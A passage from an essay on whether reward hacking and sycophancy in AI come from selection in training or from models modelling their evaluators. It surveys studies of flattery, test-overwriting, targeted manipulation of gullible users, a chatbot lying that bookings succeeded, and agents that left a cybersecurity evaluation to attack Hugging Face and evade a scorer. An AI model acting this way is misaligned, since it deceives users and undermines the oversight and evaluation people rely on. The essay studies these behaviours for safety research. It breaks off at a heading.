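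Unlike the robot hand, GPT-4o had information about its judges. The users who rated its answers had also written the prompts, which often included an opinion or a plan. But a model can give each user a different answer that suits them by following one rule, which is to affirm whatever view the prompt contains. The model must recognise the user's view to answer at all, and it can then affirm that view without predicting how the user will rate the answer.

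If agreeable answers earned more approval, giving approval more weight would have strengthened this rule. Selection is therefore enough to explain what OpenAI reported. The company's account does not settle whether GPT-4o also used beliefs about what its users would reward.

### Later research on sycophancy

Later research supports the assumption that people approve of flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several companies and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In experiments with 2,405 participants, people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and had more trust in the models that gave them. A single conversation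 with a sycophantic model also left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with probability p before training. If training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty, the probability of agreement changes by

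p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

An answer with reward r has weight e^(kr), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. The average weight is m₁ for agreeing answers, m₀ for answers that correct the user, and Z for all answers. Agreement increases only if m₁ is greater than m₀, and the factor p(1 − p), where p is the initial rate of agreement, makes the change small if the model almost never agreed at first. For example, if agreeing answers have 2.7 times the weight of corrections, agreement rises from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%.

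To measure how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt in a set where the user had made a mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. These opposite results follow directly from the scores and are hard to explain by a general wish to please.

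Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, because raters may favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. They did not test this conjecture, which would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, where users rate answers to their own prompts.

A sycophantic model may have information about the truth even if it has none about its judge. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied 12 openly available models and found that many of the same attention heads (small components of a model) carry a signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model assesses the statement alone and when a user presses it to agree. When Pandey switched these heads off in one small model, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). The signal had apparently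 been helping to keep the model from agreeing with wrong statements under pressure. It represents error rather than what the evaluator accepts, so the finding is compatible with selection without representation of the evaluator.

### Common, simple and the same for every judge

In all three cases, the exploit was probably common from the start. A randomly moving hand would often have passed in front of the object. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model already invented evidence, and language models often agree with users before anyone trains them on approval. Training could therefore reinforce the exploit without any search for a weakness in the evaluator.

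The exploits were also simple. The hand had to be in roughly the right place, the arguments had to sound consistent and well supported, and the chatbot had to agree. None of these required a long plan whose early steps would help only at the end.

Finally, the same exploit worked on many judges, unlike manipulation aimed only at selected users. Anyone who saw the robot through that camera could make the same mistake. In Wen and colleagues' study, at least 71% of the judges in each of the three comparisons made more errors when judging output from the models after RLHF, although the models had trained against automatic checks, not against those judges.

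Researchers have tested whether a model's sycophancy depends on who the user is. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions together with a user's wrong opinion, and the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. A model's rate of agreement varied by at most 4.4 percentage points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, and the models' internal states for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. The models agreed more often when the opinion began with "I believe" than with "They believe". They may give special weight to the person they are answering, or they may only have learned to respond to the words "I believe".

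*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small models on medical questions with a hint that attributed a wrong answer to someone else. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the model. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. Models can therefore take account of who holds an opinion. But the physician was a source of information and would not judge the answer, so deferring to the physician does not require any belief about what the evaluator will accept.

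## Exploits that are rare or need many steps

The false grasp, the invented evidence and the flattery were probably all common before training rewarded them. Selection is less likely to reinforce an exploit that the policy rarely produces, because reward can strengthen only what the policy has sampled. Suppose an exploit has a base rate (its probability per episode before training has reinforced it) of one in a million. The chance that it occurs at least once in a run of 100,000 episodes is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10%. In the other 90% or so of runs, it is never rewarded because it never occurs, however highly the evaluator would have scored it.

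A system that knew what its evaluator checked could work out an exploit it had never tried. A rare exploit with many steps therefore seems to require such knowledge, which favours the rival view. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the exploit was when training began and on whether training rewarded anything that led up to it.

### How long a rare exploit takes to spread

After an exploit first occurs, it still has to become common. Suppose a policy chooses an exploit with probability p and an ordinary answer otherwise, and the exploit always scores D more. A softmax policy has an adjustable number, called a logit, for each output. The exploit's logit minus the ordinary answer's logit equals ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the exploit. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that under ordinary policy-gradient training, each logit changes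 at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score.

The exploit's advantage is (1 − p)D and the ordinary answer's is −pD. Multiplying each by the output's probability gives rates of p(1 − p)D and −p(1 − p)D, so the gap between the logits widens at a rate of 2Dp(1 − p). The log-odds change at a rate of (dp/dt) / (p(1 − p)). Setting the two equal gives

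dp/dt = 2Dp²(1 − p)²

Under the replicator equation, the rate would be Dp(1 − p). The difference matters most when p is small, because p² is far smaller than p. If D is 0.5 and the exploit starts at one in 10,000 outputs, it takes about 10,000 time units to reach half of all outputs, compared with about 18 under the replicator equation. (These units absorb the learning rate, so they are not training steps.) About 9,000 of the 10,000 units pass before the exploit reaches one in 1,000, while the climb from 1% to 50% takes about 108. A developer would see almost no exploitation for most of the run, and then see it spread rapidly.

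Competition from other answers can delay an exploit further. Mei and Osband simulated a policy with three outputs that scored 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and had starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Ordinary training first moved towards the output that scored 0.9, and took more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. While the poor output kept the average score low, the second-best output also scored above average, and its probability grew faster than the best output's because it was more common. By the same reasoning, an exploit that always passes could take a long time to overtake honest answers that pass 90% of the time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a more extreme example, in which training stayed near an inferior policy for about eight million iterations.

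Practical algorithms reduce this delay in several ways. Entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, made training much faster in the eight-million-iteration example. Natural policy gradients, which account for how much each change in the weights alters the policy, restore replicator-like growth in the two-output case. Mei and Osband's method gives less weight to below-average outputs, especially rare ones.

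GRPO divides each adjusted score by the spread of scores in its group. If one attempt in a group of eight passes, its adjusted score is about 2.5. If seven pass, each gets about 0.35. In the two-output example, this division would make a rare exploit grow about five times as fast at first and cut the wait to about 2,000 units. But the maximum adjusted score in a group of eight is about 2.5, so an exploit ten times as rare would still take about ten times as long.

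The calculation agrees well with an experiment on real judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. These judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The untrained model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and no exploit took hold in 300-step control runs that started from its natural rates. Lyu and colleagues then raised the base rates by fine-tuning the model on data containing varying proportions of these answers.

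An exploit took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from these fine-tuned models. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold had the highest product of base rate and acceptance rate, but in only six did it have the highest acceptance rate. The time it took was nearly inversely proportional to that product. The softmax calculation predicts this, since it gives a rare exploit a waiting time of about 1/(2Dp). Under the replicator equation, the wait depends only on the logarithm of the base rate. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only success in its group and so got a large adjusted score.

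The base rate predicts timing less well when the training procedure also varies. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, did 325 training runs on coding tasks with loopholes and recorded when at least half of the attempts became exploits. Models that exploited more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The order of the tasks, the number of attempts at each task, the learning rate and chance all affected the timing. Reordering the same tasks could extend training by 96.6% before exploits became that common.

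### Partial credit for the early steps

An exploit that needs several steps is rarer still, because the probabilities multiply. If a policy takes each of six necessary steps with probability 0.1, given that it has taken the previous ones, it completes all six once in a million attempts. A run of 100,000 episodes would contain 0.1 occurrences on average.

Now suppose training also rewards the first three steps and raises the probability of each to 0.9. The policy then completes the sequence with probability 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.00073, so the complete exploit should occur about 73 times in 100,000 episodes. Training can then start to reinforce it, although no part of the policy planned the early steps to lead to the later ones.

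In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much such partial credit matters, using digital organisms like those that evolved to evade Ofria's replication test. In this experiment, organisms got to run their code faster if they performed logic functions. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and reports at each position whether they match. An organism earned nothing for EQU if it got a single position wrong, and the shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

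The organisms needed some simpler functions to build on before EQU could evolve, but no particular one was essential. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did, although those populations tried more variants (an average of 21.5 million, against 12.2 million). The researchers also withheld the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 combinations. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, including at least one under every combination.

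In the population that the researchers traced most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. A single mutation separated this organism from a parent that could not perform EQU, and 22 of the 35 instructions also served simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut the organism's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that earlier mutation, EQU disappeared. Someone who saw only the final organism might have wrongly concluded that so many cooperating parts could not have arisen without foresight.

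Lenski and colleagues gave larger rewards for harder functions, but an exploit has no such series of rewarded steps unless training happens to provide one. Ordinary work may provide part of it. A coding agent that reads the test files, finds out why a command failed and looks for another way to run it will often do better at honest tasks, and all of these steps could also be part of an exploit. Ordinary work does not reinforce steps that help only with the exploit. If the evaluator scores only the final result and every attempt in a group fails, all the adjusted scores are zero, so the GRPO update does not reflect how close any attempt came.

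### What raises the odds

Language models are trained on text describing many exploits before reinforcement learning begins, so a base rate of one in a million may be far too low for them. Later stages of training can raise the rate further. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

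Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated when it could not solve a puzzle. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the test, so about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. When reinforcement learning resumed, several models began to cheat within 100 steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

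o4-mini's cheats passed the test and entered the training data, so the test had selected exploits here before reinforcement learning started. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by replacing the test with one that always passed. A smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The examples had apparently taught Qwen2.5-7B a particular trick as well as a tendency to cheat. A model could copy a cheat without sharing whatever understanding of the test o4-mini had when devising it.

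One exploit can also help another spread. Lyu and colleagues ran four tests in which one worthless answer was more common at the start and the judge accepted another more often. The more common answer spread first in every test, but in three of them the more accepted one later replaced it. By then the first exploit filled most groups and had raised the average score, so only an answer that passed even more often could spread. The three replacements had started with a lower product of base rate and acceptance rate than any exploit that took hold in the main runs.

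*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a related effect in three models whose weights did not change. The models played series of games and could remember earlier ones. They often needed several games, with wins and losses, before they found a way to cheat, and after cheating once they were much more likely to cheat again. Memory of a trick that worked could explain the repeated cheating, so the result is only weak evidence that small exploits lead to more ambitious ones.

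Training runs can also be much longer than 100,000 episodes. A one-in-a-million exploit has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in three million episodes, and Deng and colleagues' experiments on small models produced more than 19 million attempts in total. Longer runs help more with making an exploit occur at all than with making it more common. After it first occurs, the exploit is still rare, and many unrelated updates will follow before it occurs again.

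### EleutherAI's attempts to produce hacking

The research group EleutherAI did not find it easy to produce reward hacking by giving a capable model many loopholes, which suggests that these factors don't always make up for rarity. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from adding a particular comment to tricks that were difficult for the best open coding models. Each problem contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

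EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs let the models try again after feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measured rate of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. The measured rate was itself too high, because it included honest but faulty attempts that had passed weak tests.

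In a further experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it did not, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's lower tendency to use exploits unasked helps explain why it learned to hack so slowly through reinforcement learning.

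These failures are evidence against the idea that a model will soon exploit any loophole within its abilities. They do not specifically support the rival view, since a model trying to satisfy its evaluator should have used the hints. They also do not show that longer runs or other models would have failed. The small model in *Steering RL Training* learned to exploit its loophole, and two of Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to exploit theirs without any preparation.

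A follow-up by EleutherAI traced how exploits first appear by fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some kinds of exploit and repeatedly testing it on others. At the first checkpoint, the model produced exploits in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts. Four kinds, generally among the more complicated, appeared only much later. EleutherAI also searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint and in 16.7% of 192 exploits at a later one. EleutherAI described the exploits as looking accidental at first and beginning to look deliberate only later.

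If reinforcement learning follows the same course, it could first reinforce exploits the model finds by accident, then reinforce reasoning about exploits once that reasoning produces them more reliably. This experiment cannot show whether reinforcement learning does this, because the model learned from examples rather than rewards. A model can also think about cheating without using any of the words on the list.

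### Exploits that training never rewarded

Some exploits appear even though training never rewarded them. In an early example, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly sophisticated loopholes. According to the summary in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), this made the models exploit the remaining tasks more, and could even lead them to manipulate the reward function directly.

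Selection of that exploit cannot explain such a result, because the models had not yet been rewarded for manipulating the reward function. But many outputs share the same weights, so selection could have strengthened something broader that produces the new exploit among other behaviors.

Rewarding exploits on some tasks could make rare exploits on other tasks more common. Suppose the log-odds of exploiting each task are the sum of a task-specific number and a number, s, shared by all tasks. Rewarding exploits on some tasks raises s. If s rises by 4, the odds of every exploit grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 on a task not used in training would then occur about once in 185 attempts. Deng and colleagues built a similar link into their simulator of training, so results on one task can change the model's behaviour on others.

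The calculation does not specify what s stands for. It might be a tendency to remove whatever is causing an error, which requires no information about the evaluator, or a tendency to find out what the evaluator checks and then satisfy it, which is close to reward-seeking. Both tendencies would earn reward on the training tasks and could produce new exploits. The diversity of those tasks may affect which tendency training favours.

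Hu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic raised the rate of exploits without rewarding any. They continued the pretraining of several models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set of documents described Anthropic's model Claude as driven to maximise reward and prone to hacking, and the other described Claude as never hacking. The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, and told them that nobody would see their written reasoning.

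Training the largest model on documents about a Claude that hacks raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% and its rate of reasoning about how to get reward from 0.5% to 7.3%. Training it on documents describing the opposite lowered reward hacking to 3.5%. The results were less consistent in some of the other models, one of which did not hack more often after training on documents about a Claude that hacks.

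More serious exploits stayed rare. Hu and colleagues first trained versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. They then gave these models coding problems along with the grading program, which included comments explaining a flaw in it. The model trained on documents about hacking tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. The model not trained on such documents tried in 0.02% and never succeeded. More realistic training afterwards brought the rate back to zero or close to it.

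These increases came from training the models to predict the documents' text, not from selection by reward. They still matter because they produce behavior that selection can then reinforce. An exploit that succeeds in 0.03% of attempts would occur about 30 times in 100,000 episodes. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more afterwards, but those previously trained on documents about a Claude that hacks showed much more reward-seeking. The same rewards can therefore produce models with different reasoning, depending on their earlier training.

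### The agents that left their evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Because of an oversight in the test, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

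METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It detected an interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, in 97 of them. The main motive seemed to be this interest for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The sample included only agents that had joined the attack, so the figures do not describe OpenAI's agents in general.

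The agents' mistake about the scorer is more informative than the percentages. After reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right. They could already get right answers illegitimately, but they held off relying on that method and worked hard to get past the check on how answers were obtained. As METR understands it, OpenAI never implemented that check, and the answers would have passed.

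A habit fitted to the scorer that OpenAI actually used would have led the agents to submit their answers. Their behaviour depended on what they believed about the scorer, and they had formed that belief by reading, without any reward from this scorer. This comes close to the test for a representation of the evaluator, although nobody changed the agents' belief to see whether their behaviour would change. They might also have met stricter scorers in training and learned to be cautious whenever a text described one, but such a fixed response would not easily explain their long and varied efforts to learn more about this particular scorer.

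Oddly, agents that worried about how the scorer would judge their actions seemed unconcerned that it might read their written reasoning. METR is not sure why, but suggests that they may have learned this indifference in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, the same agents had both explicit beliefs about their evaluator and a habit produced by selection.

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Training is very unlikely to have rewarded this whole course of action, which involved many agents and particular circumstances. But it may have rewarded parts of the behaviour, since OpenAI has said that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. Reward could also have strengthened the agents' interest in the scoring itself, if attempts that began by finding out about the scorer passed more often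 than others.

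## Exploits fitted to a particular evaluator

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had fitted their behaviour to one scorer that they had read about. Other systems mislead one evaluator and deal honestly with another. They may know whom they can fool, as a student who cheats only when the lenient teacher is marking presumably does. But they could also treat the two evaluators differently without knowing what either will accept, as long as some cue goes with each.

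### Two evaluators and two labels

Suppose a program that runs tests grades half of a model's coding tasks, labeled "auto", and a human reviewer grades the other half, labeled "staff". Honest answers pass 70% of the time with either evaluator. An exploit, such as skipping the difficult test, always passes with the program but passes only 5% of the time with the reviewer. At the start, the model uses the exploit in 5% of its attempts under each label.

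If each label has its own replicator equation, the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of e^(0.3t) on "auto" tasks and shrink by a factor of e^(0.65t) on "staff" tasks. By time 10, the model uses the exploit in 51% of "auto" tasks and in fewer than one in 10,000 "staff" tasks. By time 20, the "auto" figure is above 95%.

A network uses the same weights for both kinds of task, so it also has to learn to separate them. Let the log-odds of the exploit be b + c on "auto" tasks and b − c on "staff" tasks, where b is the general tendency to use the exploit and c is the effect of the label. On "auto" tasks, reward raises both b and c. On "staff" tasks, it lowers b − c by lowering b and raising c. Both evaluators therefore raise c, while their effects on b partly cancel. With these pass rates, c at first rises nearly three times as fast as b falls (0.95 against 0.35).

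The model has learned only to tell two words apart. The calculation doesn't depend on what the labels mean, and it would give the same result if they were "red" and "blue".

Without labels, the exploit would die out, because its average pass rate of 52.5% is below the 70% for honest answers. It would take over only if the program marked more than about 68% of the tasks. With labels, it can survive even if the program marks few tasks, but only if the labels are reliable. If the program marks only 2% of tasks and one in 100 of the reviewer's tasks is mislabelled "auto", about a third of "auto" tasks go to the reviewer, which is just enough to make the exploit die out. If only one in 200 is mislabelled, the exploit spreads.

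### Users who were open to manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of targeting in a language model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on feedback from another model, which simulated users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. They used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones, then repeated the cycle.

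In one setting, users told the chatbot about a problem such as gambling or smoking. When every user gave high ratings for encouragement, the model learned within a few cycles to encourage the habit. Williams and colleagues then made most users prefer sound advice and left the rest manipulable. Each user came with a short profile, which implied that the manipulable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the others appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because those tests did not contain the details that marked users as manipulable.

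Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they mixed standard safety data into the training data, but the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. The models' scores on safety tests improved anyway, which could give a developer false confidence.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it had an odd effect when the chatbot booked tickets with a tool that always failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped lying and steered users away from booking instead. The filter's instructions classed hiding an error as deception, but it still missed much of this subtler behaviour. In effect, training reinforced behaviour that both earned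 good user ratings and passed the filter.

### What the model had to detect

Williams and colleagues worried that describing users as "gullible" came too close to telling the model which ones it could manipulate. They therefore ran a version in which the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for the manipulable half of users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

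Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to manipulate, so the model must have learned the connection from the ratings. This is almost exactly the case of the two labels. The model in the original experiment may still have used the meaning of "gullible", which it would have learned in pretraining, but the colour version shows that this wasn't necessary.

Another version gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their replies. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. This looks more like assessing the user, but a simple rule of offering a little encouragement and continuing if the user welcomes it could produce the same behaviour.

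We can't tell from the model's written reasoning how it chose its advice. In a version trained with 10% manipulable users, the reasoning almost always defended harmful advice as being for the user's own good. These justifications don't involve any calculation about ratings, but training may have taught the model to produce them even if they played no part in its choice.

Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers. It therefore can't target individual annotators and can only use exploits that work on most of them, like the false grasp that fooled anyone watching through the camera.

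Later work found targeting in an experiment that did not train models to do it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then instructed the model to get the customer to take the other one. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" in one and "Money is not an issue for me right now" in the other.

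Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or lack of money to promote the company's option. In the nine open models, the instruction increased this use of the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Two GPT models showed no significant targeting of this kind, and one of them, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly promoted the company's option at all.

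These customers were not evaluators, since their choices did not earn the models any reward, but the experiment shows that a model can adapt to a weakness that someone reveals in a single sentence. The pattern looks more like familiar sales talk than a search for the easiest target. The models typically promised anxious customers relief and told customers short of money that the option was a saving or an investment. The open models used a customer's admission that they didn't understand the product less often than a customer's claim to be well informed, although one might expect a manipulator to concentrate on people who make that admission.

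A model might also choose who evaluates it. One setting in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) has a customer-service model with instructions to share a link where customers can rate it. The test compares how often the model withholds the link from hostile and friendly customers. A model might withhold the link from hostile customers because it expects a bad rating, or because it has learned not to ask angry people for favours. The comparison alone can't distinguish these explanations.

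### Cuckoos and drongos

Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and many hosts reject eggs that look wrong. According to *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos*, European cuckoos lay about 16 types of egg, which match the eggs of their most common hosts.

*Ecological Context Constrains Host‐Associated Genetic Structure in the Common Cuckoo* describes a case in South Korea. On the mainland, one of the cuckoo's main hosts is the vinous-throated parrotbill, which rejects eggs unlike its own. Cuckoos that use this host lay blue eggs that closely match the parrotbill's. On Jeju Island, where parrotbills do not breed, cuckoos mainly use the meadow bunting and lay whitish eggs like the bunting's.

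A female cuckoo inherits the colour of her eggs rather than choosing it. The colour comes from her mother alone, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Cuckoos* (2025). *Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* traces females that lay blue eggs to a maternal line about 2.6 million years old. These females are indistinguishable from other common cuckoos in the DNA that comes from both parents. A female can therefore mate with a male raised by a different host, and her daughters' eggs will still match those of her own host.

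Selection has fitted cuckoos to several evaluators by giving different lineages different eggs, so no cuckoo has to switch between egg types. Each female only has to find the right kind of nest. Antonov, Stokke and colleagues (2012) point out in *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals* that to pick the nests whose eggs best matched hers, a cuckoo would also have to know what her own eggs looked like.

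Fork-tailed drongos adjust much more quickly. These African birds follow other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and give genuine alarm calls when a predator approaches. They also give false alarms, then steal the food the frightened animals leave behind. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports on a study of 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. Individual drongos used between 9 and 32 types of alarm call, many copied from other species.

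Flower and colleagues played babblers three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart. Babblers that heard the same call three times reacted less by the third, but those that heard a different third call reacted as strongly as before. Wild drongos behaved as if exploiting this. In 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target, they changed their call about 74% of the time, and did so more often after a failed attempt. After a failure, drongos that changed their call succeeded more often than those that repeated it, although this result is based on only 60 attempts and is barely statistically significant.

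Learning from success can explain much of this. A drongo that remembers which calls have worked on which species will come to use different calls for different targets, much as the model learned separate habits for two labels. Drongos imitated a species' own alarm more often when robbing that species than when robbing others. But in the playback experiments, babblers reacted no more strongly to imitations of their own alarm than to imitations of a starling's. Flower and colleagues suggest that copying the target's alarm may be a useful rule of thumb.

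Switching calls after a failure requires more than a record of past success. If a call has worked 40 times out of 50, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 80% to 78%, so a drongo that always used the call with the best record would probably use it again. A drongo that gives much more weight to the latest result would switch, as would one that follows the rule "change the call that has just failed". The rule works because babblers stop responding to repeated calls, but a drongo can follow it without knowing why it works.

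Neither rule explains where the calls come from, since learning from success can only select among calls that a bird already makes. Such learning also would not lead a drongo to change its call before a failure, for example because it had heard another drongo use the same call on the same babblers that morning. That behaviour would be much better evidence that the bird has some grasp of what babblers believe. Flower and colleagues note that researchers often take flexible deception as evidence of an ability to understand other minds, but caution that different mechanisms may produce similar behaviour in different species.

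### An evaluator met for the first time

All these cases depend on past results with the same kind of evaluator. The model had received ratings from users who liked red, the cuckoo's ancestors had laid in the same host's nests, and the drongo had seen its last call fail. Ofria's digital organisms had to evolve again each time he changed his test. Cues cannot explain how a system exploits a new evaluator's weakness at the first attempt when it has learned about that evaluator only from a description in words.

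Suppose experimenters invent 20 graders, each with a different arbitrary weakness. One passes any essay that mentions a lighthouse, and another passes any essay with exactly seven paragraphs. Each prompt describes one grader, and the model gets one attempt with no feedback. The model has never been rewarded for matching any of these descriptions with the essay that would exploit it. A model that wrote the same kind of essay every time out of habit might exploit one grader in 20. A model that picked an exploit at random would also succeed one time in 20, and would have a one in 3.2 million chance of succeeding with five graders in a row. A model that regularly succeeded would have to be using the descriptions.

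*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes fairly close to this test. Its prompts asked for one kind of number, while a field containing grading information rewarded an odd number. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 often followed the grading information instead of the instruction, more often than an earlier version or the released model did. It did not follow the grading information when the field described a cost or a loss, but it still did when the experimenters encoded the information in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. Training is unlikely to have rewarded a response to that exact string, so a habit tied to particular words is a poor explanation of the behavior.

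But the hint also gave away the answer, so the model did not have to find a weakness itself. An example from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues required a little more initiative. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The prompt said the check was loose. The model read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article.

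A model that fails such a test may still have beliefs about its evaluator. Højmark and colleagues warn that a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in a prompt, or treat it as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one example they selected, a model passed up the exploit and sided with users over the stated grader because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Success is also open to the objection that a new description may resemble old ones. For example, reinforcement learning may already have exposed the model to many loose format checks. In their survey, Wang and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can persist when the task or the evaluator changes, even if the exploit takes a different form. A model might therefore respond from a broad habit to a grader it has not encountered before.

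Some of the evidence fits this reply. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that exploits became between 32% and 170% more common. The increase was largest in the settings most like the models' training, which had included many coding problems. It averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere.

Collections of test tasks can have the same problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses tasks from School of Reward Hacks, in which each prompt asks for some writing or code and states an exploitable measure that determines the grade. The measures are in words, as the criterion requires, but a model trained on some of these tasks could learn to satisfy any stated measure literally and then do well on the others.

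Experimenters can reduce the problem by using nearly identical descriptions with opposite implications. One prompt might describe a grader that counts failed tests but not skipped ones, and another a grader that does the reverse. A habit based on resemblance should produce much the same response to both prompts, since they contain the same words. A model that uses the information should skip a difficult test in the first case and leave it to fail in the second. In a related experiment, researchers tell a model that its grader is strong or weak.

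One can always reply that a broader habit would handle these pairs too. To have that habit, a system would have to take in an unfamiliar description, work out what the grader accepts and produce it. Such a system represents its evaluator in the sense defined earlier, even if selection alone produced the habit.

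## When selection itself favours a model of the evaluator

Selection can produce a system that reasons about its evaluator, because an update strengthens whatever computations led to a high score. Suppose that in 1% of its attempts, a coding model thinks about what its grader will check. If those attempts pass 80% of the time and the others pass 50%, training will make such thinking more common. Whether selection favours this reasoning depends on how much it adds to the score and how quickly the model can learn habits that score as well without it.

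### A race between reward-seeking and local skill

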